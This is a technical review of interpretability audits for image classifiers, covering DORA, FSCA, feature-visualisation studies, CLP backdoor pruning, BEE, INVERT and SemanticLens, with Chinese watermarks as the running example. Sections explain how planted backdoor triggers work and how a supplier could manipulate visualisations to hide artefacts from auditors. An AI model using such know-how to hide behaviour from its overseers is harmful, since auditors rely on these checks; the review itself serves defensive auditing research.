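Bykov and colleagues inspected 1,000 pairs of logits in DenseNet-161, choosing those with the highest contrast scores from the closest 1 per cent of all 499,500 pairs. This took about three hours of human work, or 11 seconds per pair. They attributed 32 per cent of the pairs to objects that often appear together, 12.3 per cent to shared backgrounds and 2.6 per cent to a shared unnatural factor. On this basis, they describe around half of the correlations as "unintended".

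Only the last group, about 26 pairs, resembles artefacts in the narrow sense. Chinese watermarks linked "safe", "scale", "apron", "backpack", "carton" and "swab". Many of the other unintended pairs come from ordinary context, such as crabs served on plates. The researchers also found that the network relied on fishermen to recognise some kinds of fish, and that it confidently gave a fish label to a picture of a fisherman with no fish.

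Most of the remaining pairs shared a visible feature that one would expect a classifier to use. Geysers, volcanoes, steam locomotives and cannons all produce smoke or something that looks like it. Snow leopards and crossword puzzles both have a black-and-white pattern. Bykov and colleagues admit that their categories oversimplify, since two logits rarely respond alike for just one reason.

FSCA found backgrounds, which DORA is likely to miss. For example, snow connected "snowmobile", "ski" and "shovel". The connection stands out because a shovel and a snowmobile differ enough in meaning.

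To test the ranking on a known artefact, the researchers used the 21 watermark-sensitive logits in GoogLeNet and the 22 in DenseNet-161. These form 210 and 231 pairs, which FSCA should rank highly. They kept the 2.5 per cent of all pairs with the smallest EA distances, roughly 12,000, and sorted these by contrast score:

| Pairs inspected, from the top | Watermark pairs found, GoogLeNet | Watermark pairs found, DenseNet-161 |
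|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 of 210 | 0 of 231 |
| 5,000 | 38 of 210 | 32 of 231 |
| 10,000 | 52 of 210 | 42 of 231 |

The first 10,000 pairs are 2 per cent of all pairs and include 25 per cent of the watermark pairs in GoogLeNet and 18 per cent in DenseNet-161, about ten times as many as expected by chance. But only about 12,000 pairs passed the first filter, so nearly all of that improvement came from the EA distance. Among the first 5,000 pairs, ranking by contrast score yielded at most twice as many watermark pairs as picking at random from the filtered pairs. The first 1,000, the number that the researchers later inspected by hand, included no watermark pairs in DenseNet-161.

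These figures may understate FSCA's usefulness, because a single pair can be enough to reveal the watermark to an auditor. The manual inspection of DenseNet-161 found the watermark classes, although it used a stricter filter of 1 per cent. The figures also don't count any other spurious pairs among the first 1,000, since the researchers had a list only for watermarks.

The researchers also calculated EA distances between the logits of 78 ImageNet networks. The logits of more accurate networks tended to respond less alike. This fits the better models' smaller losses on ImageNet-W, but it doesn't show that the spurious connections in particular had disappeared, because a more accurate network should separate its classes better anyway.

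Unlike DORA, FSCA needs photographs and a known meaning for every neuron. WordNet supplies the meanings for ImageNet's classes, and experts could supply them for other tasks. But WordNet has no entry for an unlabelled neuron such as 154, so FSCA can show that "carton" and "apron" are connected but cannot identify the neurons in earlier layers that connect them.

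## Whether synthetic images show what a neuron detects

The watermark tests and FSCA use photographs, but DORA's data-free form relies entirely on synthetic images. If these images don't show what excites the neuron in real photographs, DORA's distances can be misleading and an auditor can misinterpret the outliers. Researchers have tested whether people can learn from such images and whether networks process them like photographs.

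### Predicting which photograph excites a neuron

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict how neurons in GoogLeNet would respond. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine images that excite a neuron strongly and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or real photographs. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's activations to make the task as easy as possible.

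In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images, 92 per cent with photographs, and about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, with no reference images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. People therefore learn something about a neuron from synthetic images, but less than from photographs. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than laypeople, so experience may not help an auditor much.

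One objection is that reference photographs have an unfair advantage over synthetic images because the images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to understand how neurons respond to natural images. That is a good reply for an auditor who has suitable photographs. But DORA is meant for auditors who don't, so the relevant comparison for them is between synthetic images and no reference images, and synthetic images are clearly better.

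A more serious problem is that people can pass the test without knowing what the neuron detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the least exciting images make it obvious that the neuron is not a corn detector, but it is still hard to tell what it does detect. A participant can then choose correctly by ruling out the wrong photograph. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the least exciting images were important to their decisions. When participants saw only one exciting image and no unexciting ones, they scored 64 per cent with a synthetic image and 73 per cent with a photograph. Photographs still did better, but both scores were much lower. An auditor has to name the pattern, which is harder than choosing between two pictures.

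*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with more than 1,900 participants and 767 neurons from nine networks. Participants scored about 80 per cent with photographs, and synthetic images were less helpful for all nine networks. Larger networks and more training data didn't make neurons easier to understand.

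They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP. Participants had to judge photographs from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and also dropped sharply with photographs. The 99th percentile is still high, but in a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 would activate the neuron more strongly. The drop in accuracy matters for artefacts because a small or faint watermark may raise a neuron's activation only moderately.

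Synthetic images were substantially more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one. Singla and Feizi used the adversarially trained kind, while DORA's searches used ordinary networks.

### Separating a feature from what accompanies it

Synthetic images should be better than photographs at separating features that occur together. The top photographs for the "Siberian husky" logit couldn't separate the effect of the dogs from that of the snow, but an optimiser should add snow only if it raises the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people benefit from this.

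Researchers took photographs that strongly excited neurons in GoogLeNet and made two copies of each. In one copy, they placed a plain square where it lowered the neuron's activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants looked at nine reference images and tried to choose the copy that excited the neuron more. To do this reliably, they had to know which part of the picture mattered to the neuron.

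In the experiment, 323 crowd workers scored 67 per cent with synthetic images, 66 to 67 per cent with the other kinds of reference image, including photographs, and 60 per cent with none. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was least hidden would have scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers who did the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The squares had a fixed size and couldn't cover a feature exactly, which may have made the task harder, but synthetic images still did not show the expected advantage.

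The results behind these averages varied widely between neurons. Participants were close to chance or slightly above it for most neurons, but did very well on a few. Borowski and colleagues had noticed in their own experiments that the easy neurons tended to have images with clear shapes or parts of objects. Neuron 154, with its rows of strokes, is probably an easy case. The other five neurons that DORA flagged in ResNet18 may be more typical, since the researchers recognised no pattern in their synthetic images.

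### The path through the network

People's difficulty with synthetic images would matter less if networks processed them like photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on the logits of an ordinary GoogLeNet. For each class, they ran photographs and synthetic images through the network and measured how similar the activations were in every layer, using Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the activations.

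They put the results on a scale where 1 means that a synthetic image of a cat is as similar to a photograph of a cat as two photographs of cats are to each other. A value of 0 means that it is only as similar as a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane. If, in some layer, the correlation is 0.5 for two cats, 0.3 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.35 for a cat and a synthetic cat, the synthetic cat scores (0.35 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

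The synthetic images' similarity scores stayed close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers and increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good synthetic image may differ from a photograph in its edges and textures, but argue that it should excite the same neurons in the middle layers, where some neurons respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

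This is good evidence that a synthetic image can raise a logit without exciting the intermediate features that a photograph would excite, which is a serious problem for anyone tracing how a network recognises a cat. The problem affects DORA less, because it compares responses within a single layer near the output, where the similarity was higher. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers can still come from different paths. They also measured only the logits of one network, and they describe the measurement as a check that a method can fail, but say that passing it doesn't prove the method trustworthy.

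### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when the image that most excites a neuron is guaranteed to show how the neuron responds to other images. Their proofs assume that pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1, and that the user knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. The user can then apply any rule to this information to predict the activation f(x) for every other image x.

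One rule always works to some extent. The user can guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, which is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For any neuron and any rule, there is another possible neuron with the same two extreme images and activations for which the rule's largest error is at least this big. It doesn't help to know that the network was trained in the usual way, by reducing its errors on a set of examples, or that the function is convex or never decreases when an input increases.

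A simple example shows why. Let u be the amount of Chinese writing in a picture and v the amount of cardboard, both from 0 to 1, and let an invented neuron compute

f(u, v) = a·u + (1 − a)·v

For any a between 0 and 1, the neuron's highest activation is 1, for a picture full of writing and cardboard, and its lowest is 0, for a picture with neither. Writing alone gives an activation of 0.9 if a is 0.9, but only 0.1 if a is 0.1. The first neuron mostly detects writing and the second mostly detects cardboard, but both have the same highest and lowest activations, for the same pictures.

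Even the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum has no guaranteed answer for such functions. Geirhos and colleagues found guarantees only under very strong assumptions, for example that the function is constant or a straight line with a single input. A user who knows a limit on how fast the activation can change between images can answer the easier question only if that limit is low.

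These worst-case results don't show that synthetic images usually mislead, and the human experiments suggest that real neurons are often more predictable than the worst case. An auditor can also generate several images per neuron and test the neuron on photographs, which gives more information than the two extremes. The few photographs that activate a neuron most would not provide a guarantee either, because they don't determine how it responds to other images.

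Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses about a network, then confirming them with other evidence. Bykov and colleagues did this for neuron 154, but their stamping test works only if the auditor has already recognised the artefact.

### Networks from an untrusted source

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can deliberately alter its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs. They therefore consider feature visualisation unreliable for audits by outsiders, such as a regulator, who did not train the network.

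This makes DORA less useful when the supplier has something to hide. DORA's distances depend on the same synthetic images, so finding no suspicious outliers would not be evidence that such a network is clean. The problem is smaller for artefacts a network learned by accident, like the Chinese watermarks, because nobody has tried to hide them. An auditor who doesn't trust the supplier should at least test the network's answers on images they choose themselves. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend looking at real photographs alongside synthetic ones, but warn that a supplier can manipulate which photographs activate a neuron most.

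### Comparing angles instead of pictures

Most of this criticism concerns what people can learn from a synthetic image. DORA's distances don't depend on that, because DORA calculates them only from the angles between response vectors. A synthetic husky may look nothing like a dog, but the angles will be about right if it excites the "husky", "malamute" and "cat" logits in roughly the same proportions as a photograph of a husky does.

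Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic images are far from natural ones, and they tested whether the angles agree anyway. They calculated the pairwise EA distances between ResNet18's 1,000 logits twice, once from photographs and once from synthetic images, with 50 images per logit in each case. They then calculated the root mean square error (RMSE) over all pairs:

RMSE = √(average of (natural distance − synthetic distance)²)

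The error fell with more optimisation steps. It was lowest when the researchers used the photographs that most excited the neurons out of a large set, which makes sense because those photographs were extreme as well. They conclude that the synthetic images generally preserve the angles.

This test answers part of the criticism because it compares the synthetic distances directly with distances from photographs. But it covers only one network and, like the comparison with word distances, only logits, whose meanings are known. Training pushes the "zebra" logit to respond to zebras and not to other classes, so its synthetic and natural images should have something in common. The agreement could be weaker in the feature-extractor layer. The test also used the pairwise form and 50 images per logit, whereas the search of ResNet18 used the layer-wise form and five images per neuron.

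An average error can also hide large errors for the pairs that matter. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 pairs are unrelated and have a distance of 0.7 in both versions. The other ten are closely related and have a natural distance of 0.2, but their synthetic distance is also 0.7. The RMSE is √(10 × 0.5² / 1,000) = 0.05, which is low even though the synthetic distances miss every relationship. The actual synthetic distances are not this bad, because they also agree to some extent with the word distances. But a low RMSE alone would not show that both versions have the same unusual neurons, which an outlier search depends on.

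The best evidence for the feature-extractor layer is still the group of character detectors around neuron 154. Tests with the stamped photographs confirmed these detectors, but only for one artefact.

### Newer ways to make the images

Recent methods are designed to make synthetic images more like photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the distribution of activations in several earlier layers roughly matches that for real reference images. It does this instead of maximising the neuron's activation.

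The method compares two distributions by sorting the values in each and matching them in order. Suppose a channel's activation map has the values 0, 0, 1 and 8 for a photograph with one eye, and 7, 7, 8 and 8 for a synthetic image with eyes everywhere. The matched values differ by 7, 7, 7 and 0, so the optimiser removes most of the eyes. Repeated patterns like these are common in older visualisations. The method also weights activations by their relevance to the neuron, calculated with LRP. For example, grass may appear in most pictures that excite a beak detector, but it should have little relevance and so largely disappear from the image.

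Görgün and colleagues report that their method produces clearer images than earlier ones for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and a user study supported this. However, the method needs photographs, which for a neuron inside the network are cropped parts of the training images that excite it most. If the available photographs lack the neuron's concept, as ImageNet lacks Star Wars, the synthetic image will probably lack it too. The method is also slow. An image for an inner neuron takes two to three minutes, so the 2,560 images that DORA used for ResNet18 would take 85 to 128 hours.

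Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a preprint, describe the choice between readable and faithful images as a trade-off. Maximising an activation can produce images unlike any photograph. Searching a collection for images above some threshold tends to return many that only just pass it, and a slightly different threshold can change the selection. They propose drawing images from the distribution

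q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary images, and a larger β favours images with higher activations. Zhou and colleagues proved that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to natural images in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

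For example, suppose one image in 1,000 has a watermark and gives the neuron an activation of 10, while the rest give it an activation of 0. About 13 per cent of the drawn images would have the watermark with β at 0.5, and about 96 per cent would with β at 1. Someone could therefore see how the images change as the neuron's influence grows, instead of seeing only the extreme case.

Zhou and colleagues drew the images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and tested the method on DINOv3, a large vision network. They studied learned features that combine several neurons rather than single neurons. The generator supplies p(x), so the method again depends on a collection of images, the generator's training data. If watermarks appeared in only one image in 100,000, setting β to 1 would put them in about 18 per cent of the drawn images instead of 96 per cent.

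## Searching the weights for artefacts, 2022 to 2026

The searches described so far all need images, either photographs or synthetic ones. But a network's weights determine how it responds to every possible image, so an auditor could also look for suspicious neurons by examining the weights. Researchers have tried this both for artefacts that an attacker planted and for shortcuts that a network learned from ordinary training data.

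### Planted triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and usually changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the chosen class. The trigger can be as simple as a patch of 3 × 3 pixels.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, argued that channels that detect a trigger must be unusually sensitive to small changes in the picture. Their method, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), uses the weights to estimate how sensitive each channel could be and removes the most sensitive ones. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) describes CLP as the first backdoor defence that needs no data.

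The measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant. For a channel with output f(x), this is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of pictures x and x′. If L is 5, changing the picture by some amount can change the output by at most five times that amount. CLP uses an upper bound on L, which for channel k in layer l is

Lₖ ≤ ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

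Here wₖ holds the channel's own weights, and σ(W₁) is the largest factor by which the first layer can enlarge a change in its input. σ is defined the same way for the later layers, up to the one before the channel. Between layers, the network replaces negative values with zero, which can't enlarge a change.

Suppose a channel has only two inputs, with weights 3 and 4, so its weight vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Raising the inputs by 0.6 and 0.8, a change of length 1, raises the output by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and no other change of length 1 has a larger effect. If the weights were 0.3 and 0.4, a change of length 1 could change the output by at most 0.5.

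All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so CLP ignores these and compares only the channels' own weights. For a convolutional channel, it arranges the weights in a matrix and computes the largest singular value, which approximates how much the filter can amplify a change. Many networks rescale each channel's output through batch normalisation, so CLP includes this rescaling in the weights before computing this value.

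CLP then removes every channel whose value exceeds

μ + u·s

where μ is the average value in the layer, s is the standard deviation and u is a setting that the user chooses. If the average is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.2 and u is 3, the cut-off is 1.6. Unlike DORA's contamination setting, this rule can leave a layer untouched. But it also fails if too many channels share the problem, because they raise the average and the standard deviation themselves. In any list of numbers, at most a tenth can be more than three standard deviations above the average. If 60 channels in a layer of 512 detected the trigger, CLP would have to miss at least nine of them at that setting.

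### What CLP removed

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks trained on two datasets, with seven kinds of backdoor for each. They measured accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate, which is the share of images from other classes that the trigger makes the network assign to the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average success rate from 98.72 to 2.81 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate fell from 97.47 to 1.89 per cent and accuracy fell by 1.04 points. The calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. The four other methods tested used 500 or 1,000 clean images, and none had a lower average success rate.

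The user still has to choose u without knowing the trigger, so they can't measure the success rate. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. They found that values between 3 and 4 generally worked across architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for the others. Someone with labelled pictures could at least check that a chosen value doesn't ruin accuracy.

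### Why a watermark channel may not stand out

A 3 × 3 patch covers less than 1 per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture, yet it has to override the rest of the picture. The network must therefore turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output. If it does this through a few channels, those channels are likely to have large weights.

In a picture of a watermarked carton, the cardboard already raises the "carton" logit, and the watermark only has to add to it. Training therefore puts less pressure on any channel to amplify a natural watermark than to amplify a trigger. Watermarks can also be much larger than triggers, in which case a channel with ordinary weights could still respond strongly. The results of Anders and colleagues on patched airplanes fit this explanation, because the patch was easy to detect only on relabelled pictures of other things.

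One of the seven attacks Zheng and colleagues tested leaves the labels of the altered pictures correct, which makes it the most similar to a natural artefact. u had to be chosen most carefully for this attack, possibly because the channels' sensitivity was less extreme, but CLP still reduced its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 2.84 per cent. All the tests used planted triggers, so they don't show whether CLP would flag a neuron like 154. A channel can also have large weights because it detects something useful.

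### How CLP has fared since

Later evaluations suggest that even planted triggers do not always stand out. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested CLP on networks that reuse an existing encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into features. They gave CLP the location of the poisoned part of the network and tried values of u from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. No value gave both high accuracy and a low attack success rate. As u fell, accuracy and attack success dropped almost together.

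Zhang and colleagues also compared each channel's bound with how much the trigger changed its activation. In a ResNet18 trained from scratch on poisoned pictures, channels with a higher bound tended to respond more to the trigger, as Zheng and colleagues had found. In a ResNet18 encoder that an attacker had poisoned directly, this relationship wasn't clear, and the channels involved in the trigger's effect were more dispersed. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and two of their three tests applied CLP to a kind of layer it wasn't designed for. The third test, on poisoned encoders, didn't have this layer problem and is the closest to downloading a network from an unknown source.

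Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, raised the more basic objection that most channels in Zheng and colleagues' own data react to the trigger at least a little, and don't form two separate groups that a cut-off could divide. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) reports that CLP usually lowered both accuracy and attack success when some classes had far more training pictures than others.

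### Class weights that move towards a shortcut

CLP returns only the positions of suspicious channels. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that returns phrases such as "firemen". The method is named WASP in an earlier version of the paper and BEE in the version published in 2026.

BEE needs a network such as CLIP, which converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP gives a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings, so the embedding of "fire truck" can already serve as a rough detector of fire trucks. BEE keeps CLIP fixed and adds a last layer with one list of weights per class. Each list starts as the embedding of the class name and is then trained on labelled pictures. If many pictures of fire trucks include firefighters, the weights for "fire truck" can move towards the embedding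 of "firemen", because this helps to classify the training pictures.

After training, BEE compares each class's weights wₖ with the embedding e(c) of each candidate concept c:

score(k, c) = wₖ · e(c) − minⱼ wⱼ · e(c)

The second term is the lowest similarity between the concept and any class. Subtracting it lowers the scores of concepts that resemble every class. Suppose "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to "fire truck" and its lowest similarity to any class is 0.02. Its score for "fire truck" is then 0.28. A vague phrase such as "close view" might have a similarity of 0.25 to "fire truck" but a lowest similarity of 0.20, so it would score only 0.05.

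The score uses only the final weights and doesn't measure how much they changed during training. "Firemen" may have been close to "fire truck" before training, because the two appear together in the text and pictures that CLIP learned from. A high score therefore doesn't show that the new training data created the association. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate the two sources, though they think most of the shortcuts come from the new data.

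### Where the phrases come from

To produce candidate concepts, one program writes a caption for every training picture and another extracts key phrases from the captions. BEE then removes words that refer to the classes, using a language model, WordNet or both. For example, "bird in a bamboo forest" becomes "bamboo forest" when the task is to classify birds. For ImageNet, 368,170 candidates remained after filtering with WordNet alone.

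BEE ranks the candidates for each class and plots their smoothed scores from highest to lowest. It draws a straight line from the first score to the last and cuts the list where the curve lies furthest below the line, so the user doesn't have to set the length of the list. The cut usually falls where the scores stop dropping steeply.

Because of the filter, BEE cannot report a concept related to one class as a shortcut for another. For example, "dogsled" is an ImageNet class, so BEE presumably would not report dogsleds as a shortcut for "Siberian husky", even if the classifier relies on them.

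### Testing the phrases

Păduraru and colleagues tested BEE on three image datasets and two text datasets. The medical test used written notes about chest X-rays, not the X-ray images. In Waterbirds, one of the image datasets, land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water. BEE listed "forest floor" and "bamboo forest" for land birds, and "boat" and "lifeguard" for water birds.

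To check that such phrases matter, they removed every training picture that contradicted the shortcut, such as a land bird over water. They then trained a classifier with a penalty for placing a listed concept closer to one class than to the other. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 43.2 to 57.9 per cent. Random concepts that had passed the same filter raised it only to 46.6 per cent, so most of the gain came from BEE's selection. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the same method raised accuracy on the worst combination only from 9.6 to 10.4 per cent.

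For ImageNet, they used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures for each of six descriptions. Three descriptions included a concept from BEE's lists, and people checked that the pictures matched. The classifier, built on CLIP, gave these results:

| Picture | Correct class | Class that BEE linked to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% "fire truck" |
| Firemen and a peafowl | 5.3% | 93.4% "fire truck" |
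| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | 0.0% "crossword" |
| Man reading a newspaper with the dog in his lap | 0.9% | 36.6% "crossword" |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0.0% "American lobster" |
| Shrimp and pasta near the dog | 10.6% | 37.2% "American lobster" |

The firemen result is strong evidence of a shortcut, because nearly all the errors were the one BEE predicted. The shrimp result is weaker evidence. About half of those pictures received neither label, so the extra food may have distracted the classifier in other ways. "American lobster" may also have been the closest available label for shrimp. Similar pictures with an unrelated addition, such as nurses beside a peafowl, would have helped to separate these effects.

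The size of the effect also depends on the pictures. When a different generator made 20 pictures of a peafowl and a firefighter, the classifier labelled half of them correctly but still called the rest "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues reported similar results for real photographs from a small news search.

They also gave the generated pictures to other ImageNet networks. The standard ResNet-18 recognised the peafowl beside firemen in 36.8 per cent of the pictures. ResNet-50 did so in 30.1 per cent with one set of published weights and 80.1 per cent with another. The best network reached 99.7 per cent. Since these networks don't use CLIP, their errors support the view that the shortcut comes partly from ImageNet. But their results include only accuracy, not how often the wrong answer was "fire truck".

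The three ImageNet examples don't show how often BEE is right, because Păduraru and colleagues picked them from very long lists. Nobody has checked what share of the listed phrases can change a prediction.

### Data, artefacts and names

CLP, BEE and DORA, which compares neurons' responses to synthetic images, need different things and return different things:

| | DORA | CLP | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
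| Data needed for the search | None | None | Labelled training pictures, plus captions for them |
| Other requirements | A setting for the share of outliers | A cut-off, u | An encoder that shares a space with text, and a filter for class-related words |
| Artefacts found in tests | Chinese and Latin writing | Planted triggers | Objects, people and settings |
| Result | Unusual neurons, with synthetic images to interpret | Sensitive channels, with no images or names | Phrases linked to classes |

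BEE's phrases spare the auditor from guessing what a synthetic image shows, but they can only describe what the captions mention. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captions leave out details and that the embedding may not preserve fine detail in the pixels, so a faint watermark could be lost at either step. CLIP's embeddings probably do retain some trace of Chinese watermarks, since these raised its accuracy on "carton" in the tests by Li and colleagues. An auditor could add "Chinese watermark" to the candidate phrases by hand, but would first have to suspect that the watermark was an artefact the classifier used.

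BEE also examines only the class neurons in the new last layer, so it can link "firemen" to "fire truck" but can't identify the neurons inside CLIP that respond to firefighters. The hospital can't use BEE directly on its adapted ResNet18, because that network has no matching text encoder. CLP would run on it in seconds, but the hospital would then have to generate images for each flagged channel to find out what the channel detects.

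## Audits that name suspect neurons and switch them off, 2023 to 2026

DORA and CLP identify suspicious neurons or channels, but a person has to work out what these detect. MILAN had automated that step in 2022 for researchers who have photographs, and newer methods extended the automation from 2023. Most of the newer methods describe neurons in words, and in some audits the researchers then switched off the suspicious neurons and measured the effect on the classifier. Such an audit can support three claims: that a neuron responds to an artefact, that it responds to nothing else, and that the classifier's answers depend on it.

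### Finding the concept that a neuron separates best

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced INVERT, which starts with a neuron and searches a list of concepts for the one its activation detects best, as measured by AUROC. The stamping tests had started with an artefact and measured how every neuron responded to it. INVERT needs images labelled with the concepts they show. For ImageNet networks, the team used the 50,000 validation photographs, 50 from each class, and added 473 broader WordNet categories, such as "truck", to the 1,000 class names.

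Many neurons respond to something that several classes share, so INVERT also tries combinations of concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many to try them all. It therefore scores every concept and its opposite, keeps the best few, joins each of these to every other concept, and keeps the best few again until the label reaches a chosen length. If it keeps three at a time, each round tries 4 × 3 × 1,473 = 17,676 new combinations. For neuron 88 in ResNet18's feature-extractor layer, it produced three labels:

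| Label | Photographs that fit it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "recreational vehicle" OR "trailer truck" OR "garbage truck" | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| "recreational vehicle" OR "truck" AND NOT "pickup" | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| "public transport" OR "motor vehicle" AND NOT "car" | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The user can set a minimum share of photographs that a label has to fit. A higher minimum gives broader labels with lower scores, as in the table.

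As in the stamping tests, a neuron with a high AUROC may still respond to other things. If a neuron scores 0.99 for a class with 50 photographs, about 500 photographs from other classes (1% of them) will on average activate it more than a photograph of that class does.

Longer labels don't solve this. For one layer of a network trained on photographs of places, allowing a second concept in each label raised the average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.997. But two concepts joined by AND may fit only a handful of photographs, so such high scores may come from very small groups of images rather than complete descriptions.

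INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much separation if the neuron's activation were unrelated to the concept. For a neuron in ViT, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own labels had p-values below 0.005. But the test assumes the label was chosen in advance, and INVERT chooses the best of at least 1,473. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 74 of these labels would pass by chance for a neuron unrelated to all of them. Choosing the best label matters little when the AUROC is high, because chance alone would give the best of 1,000 classes an AUROC of only about 0.63.

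### A comparison with Network Dissection

An older method, Network Dissection, needs images in which someone has outlined each object. It compares the outlined area with the area where the neuron's activation map is high, and divides their overlap by the total area that they cover together. Bykov and colleagues tested both methods on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. They used two networks that label every pixel of a picture and three ordinary ImageNet classifiers:

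| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Labelling pixels | 95.1% correct | 98.8% correct |
| FCN | Labelling pixels | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet18 | Classifying images | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Classifying images | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 | Classifying images | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The gaps in the last three rows are large because the outline-based method was at a disadvantage. A class logit is a single number with no activation map to compare with an outline, and the researchers had only rectangular boxes to make the outlines from. In the two comparisons on networks that do produce maps, the methods tied in one and differed by about three classes out of 80 in the other. INVERT's main advantage is therefore that it uses labels, which take much less work to produce than outlines.

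INVERT also gave the wrong class for 13 to 27 per cent of the classifiers' logits, even though the right class was on its list. As with DORA's distances, a test on logits is weak evidence about neurons in earlier layers.

### How neuron 154 got its name

With the ordinary ImageNet labels, INVERT labelled neuron 154 "African chameleon", the best match on a list that had no label for writing. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 photographs with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. This score isn't comparable with the 0.94 in the DORA study, because the earlier test compared stamped photographs with clean copies of the same ones, while this one compared 50 watermarked photographs with a whole collection.

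Without the added pictures, an auditor who had never heard of the watermarks would have read "African chameleon" and moved on.

They also provided evidence on whether the classifier uses neuron 154, which has one of the three largest weights for the "carton" logit in ResNet18's last layer. Another of the three belongs to neuron 296, which INVERT labelled as a box detector. For a photograph of a watermarked box, neuron 296's heatmap covered the box, while neuron 154's covered only the watermark. A Chinese watermark that excites neuron 154 must therefore raise the "carton" logit through its weight, which the stamping test couldn't show. The weight doesn't show how many labels would change if someone switched the neuron off.

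### Searching a network with words

A list of labelled concepts is a serious limit, and Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoided it by using a network of the CLIP type. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the photographs that excite it most, usually 30, and crops each to the part that a heatmap marks as relevant. It converts the crops into embeddings and averages them, so that each neuron has one embedding v. An auditor can then type in a phrase with embedding q and rank the neurons by

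score = cos(q, v) − cos(e, v)

where e is the embedding of an empty phrase. Subtracting the second term removes similarity that any text at all would have. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.31 to "watermark" and 0.20 to the empty phrase, it scores 0.11. One with similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 scores only 0.01.

Searching a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for "watermark" with SemanticLens returned neurons for watermarks and for other text laid over pictures. Dreyer and colleagues write that previous studies had found such neurons "more or less by chance". This gives MILAN too little credit, because its developers had searched its neuron descriptions for words such as "text" before switching off the matching neurons. SemanticLens does make the search easier, because it accepts any phrase and needs no human descriptions of neurons.

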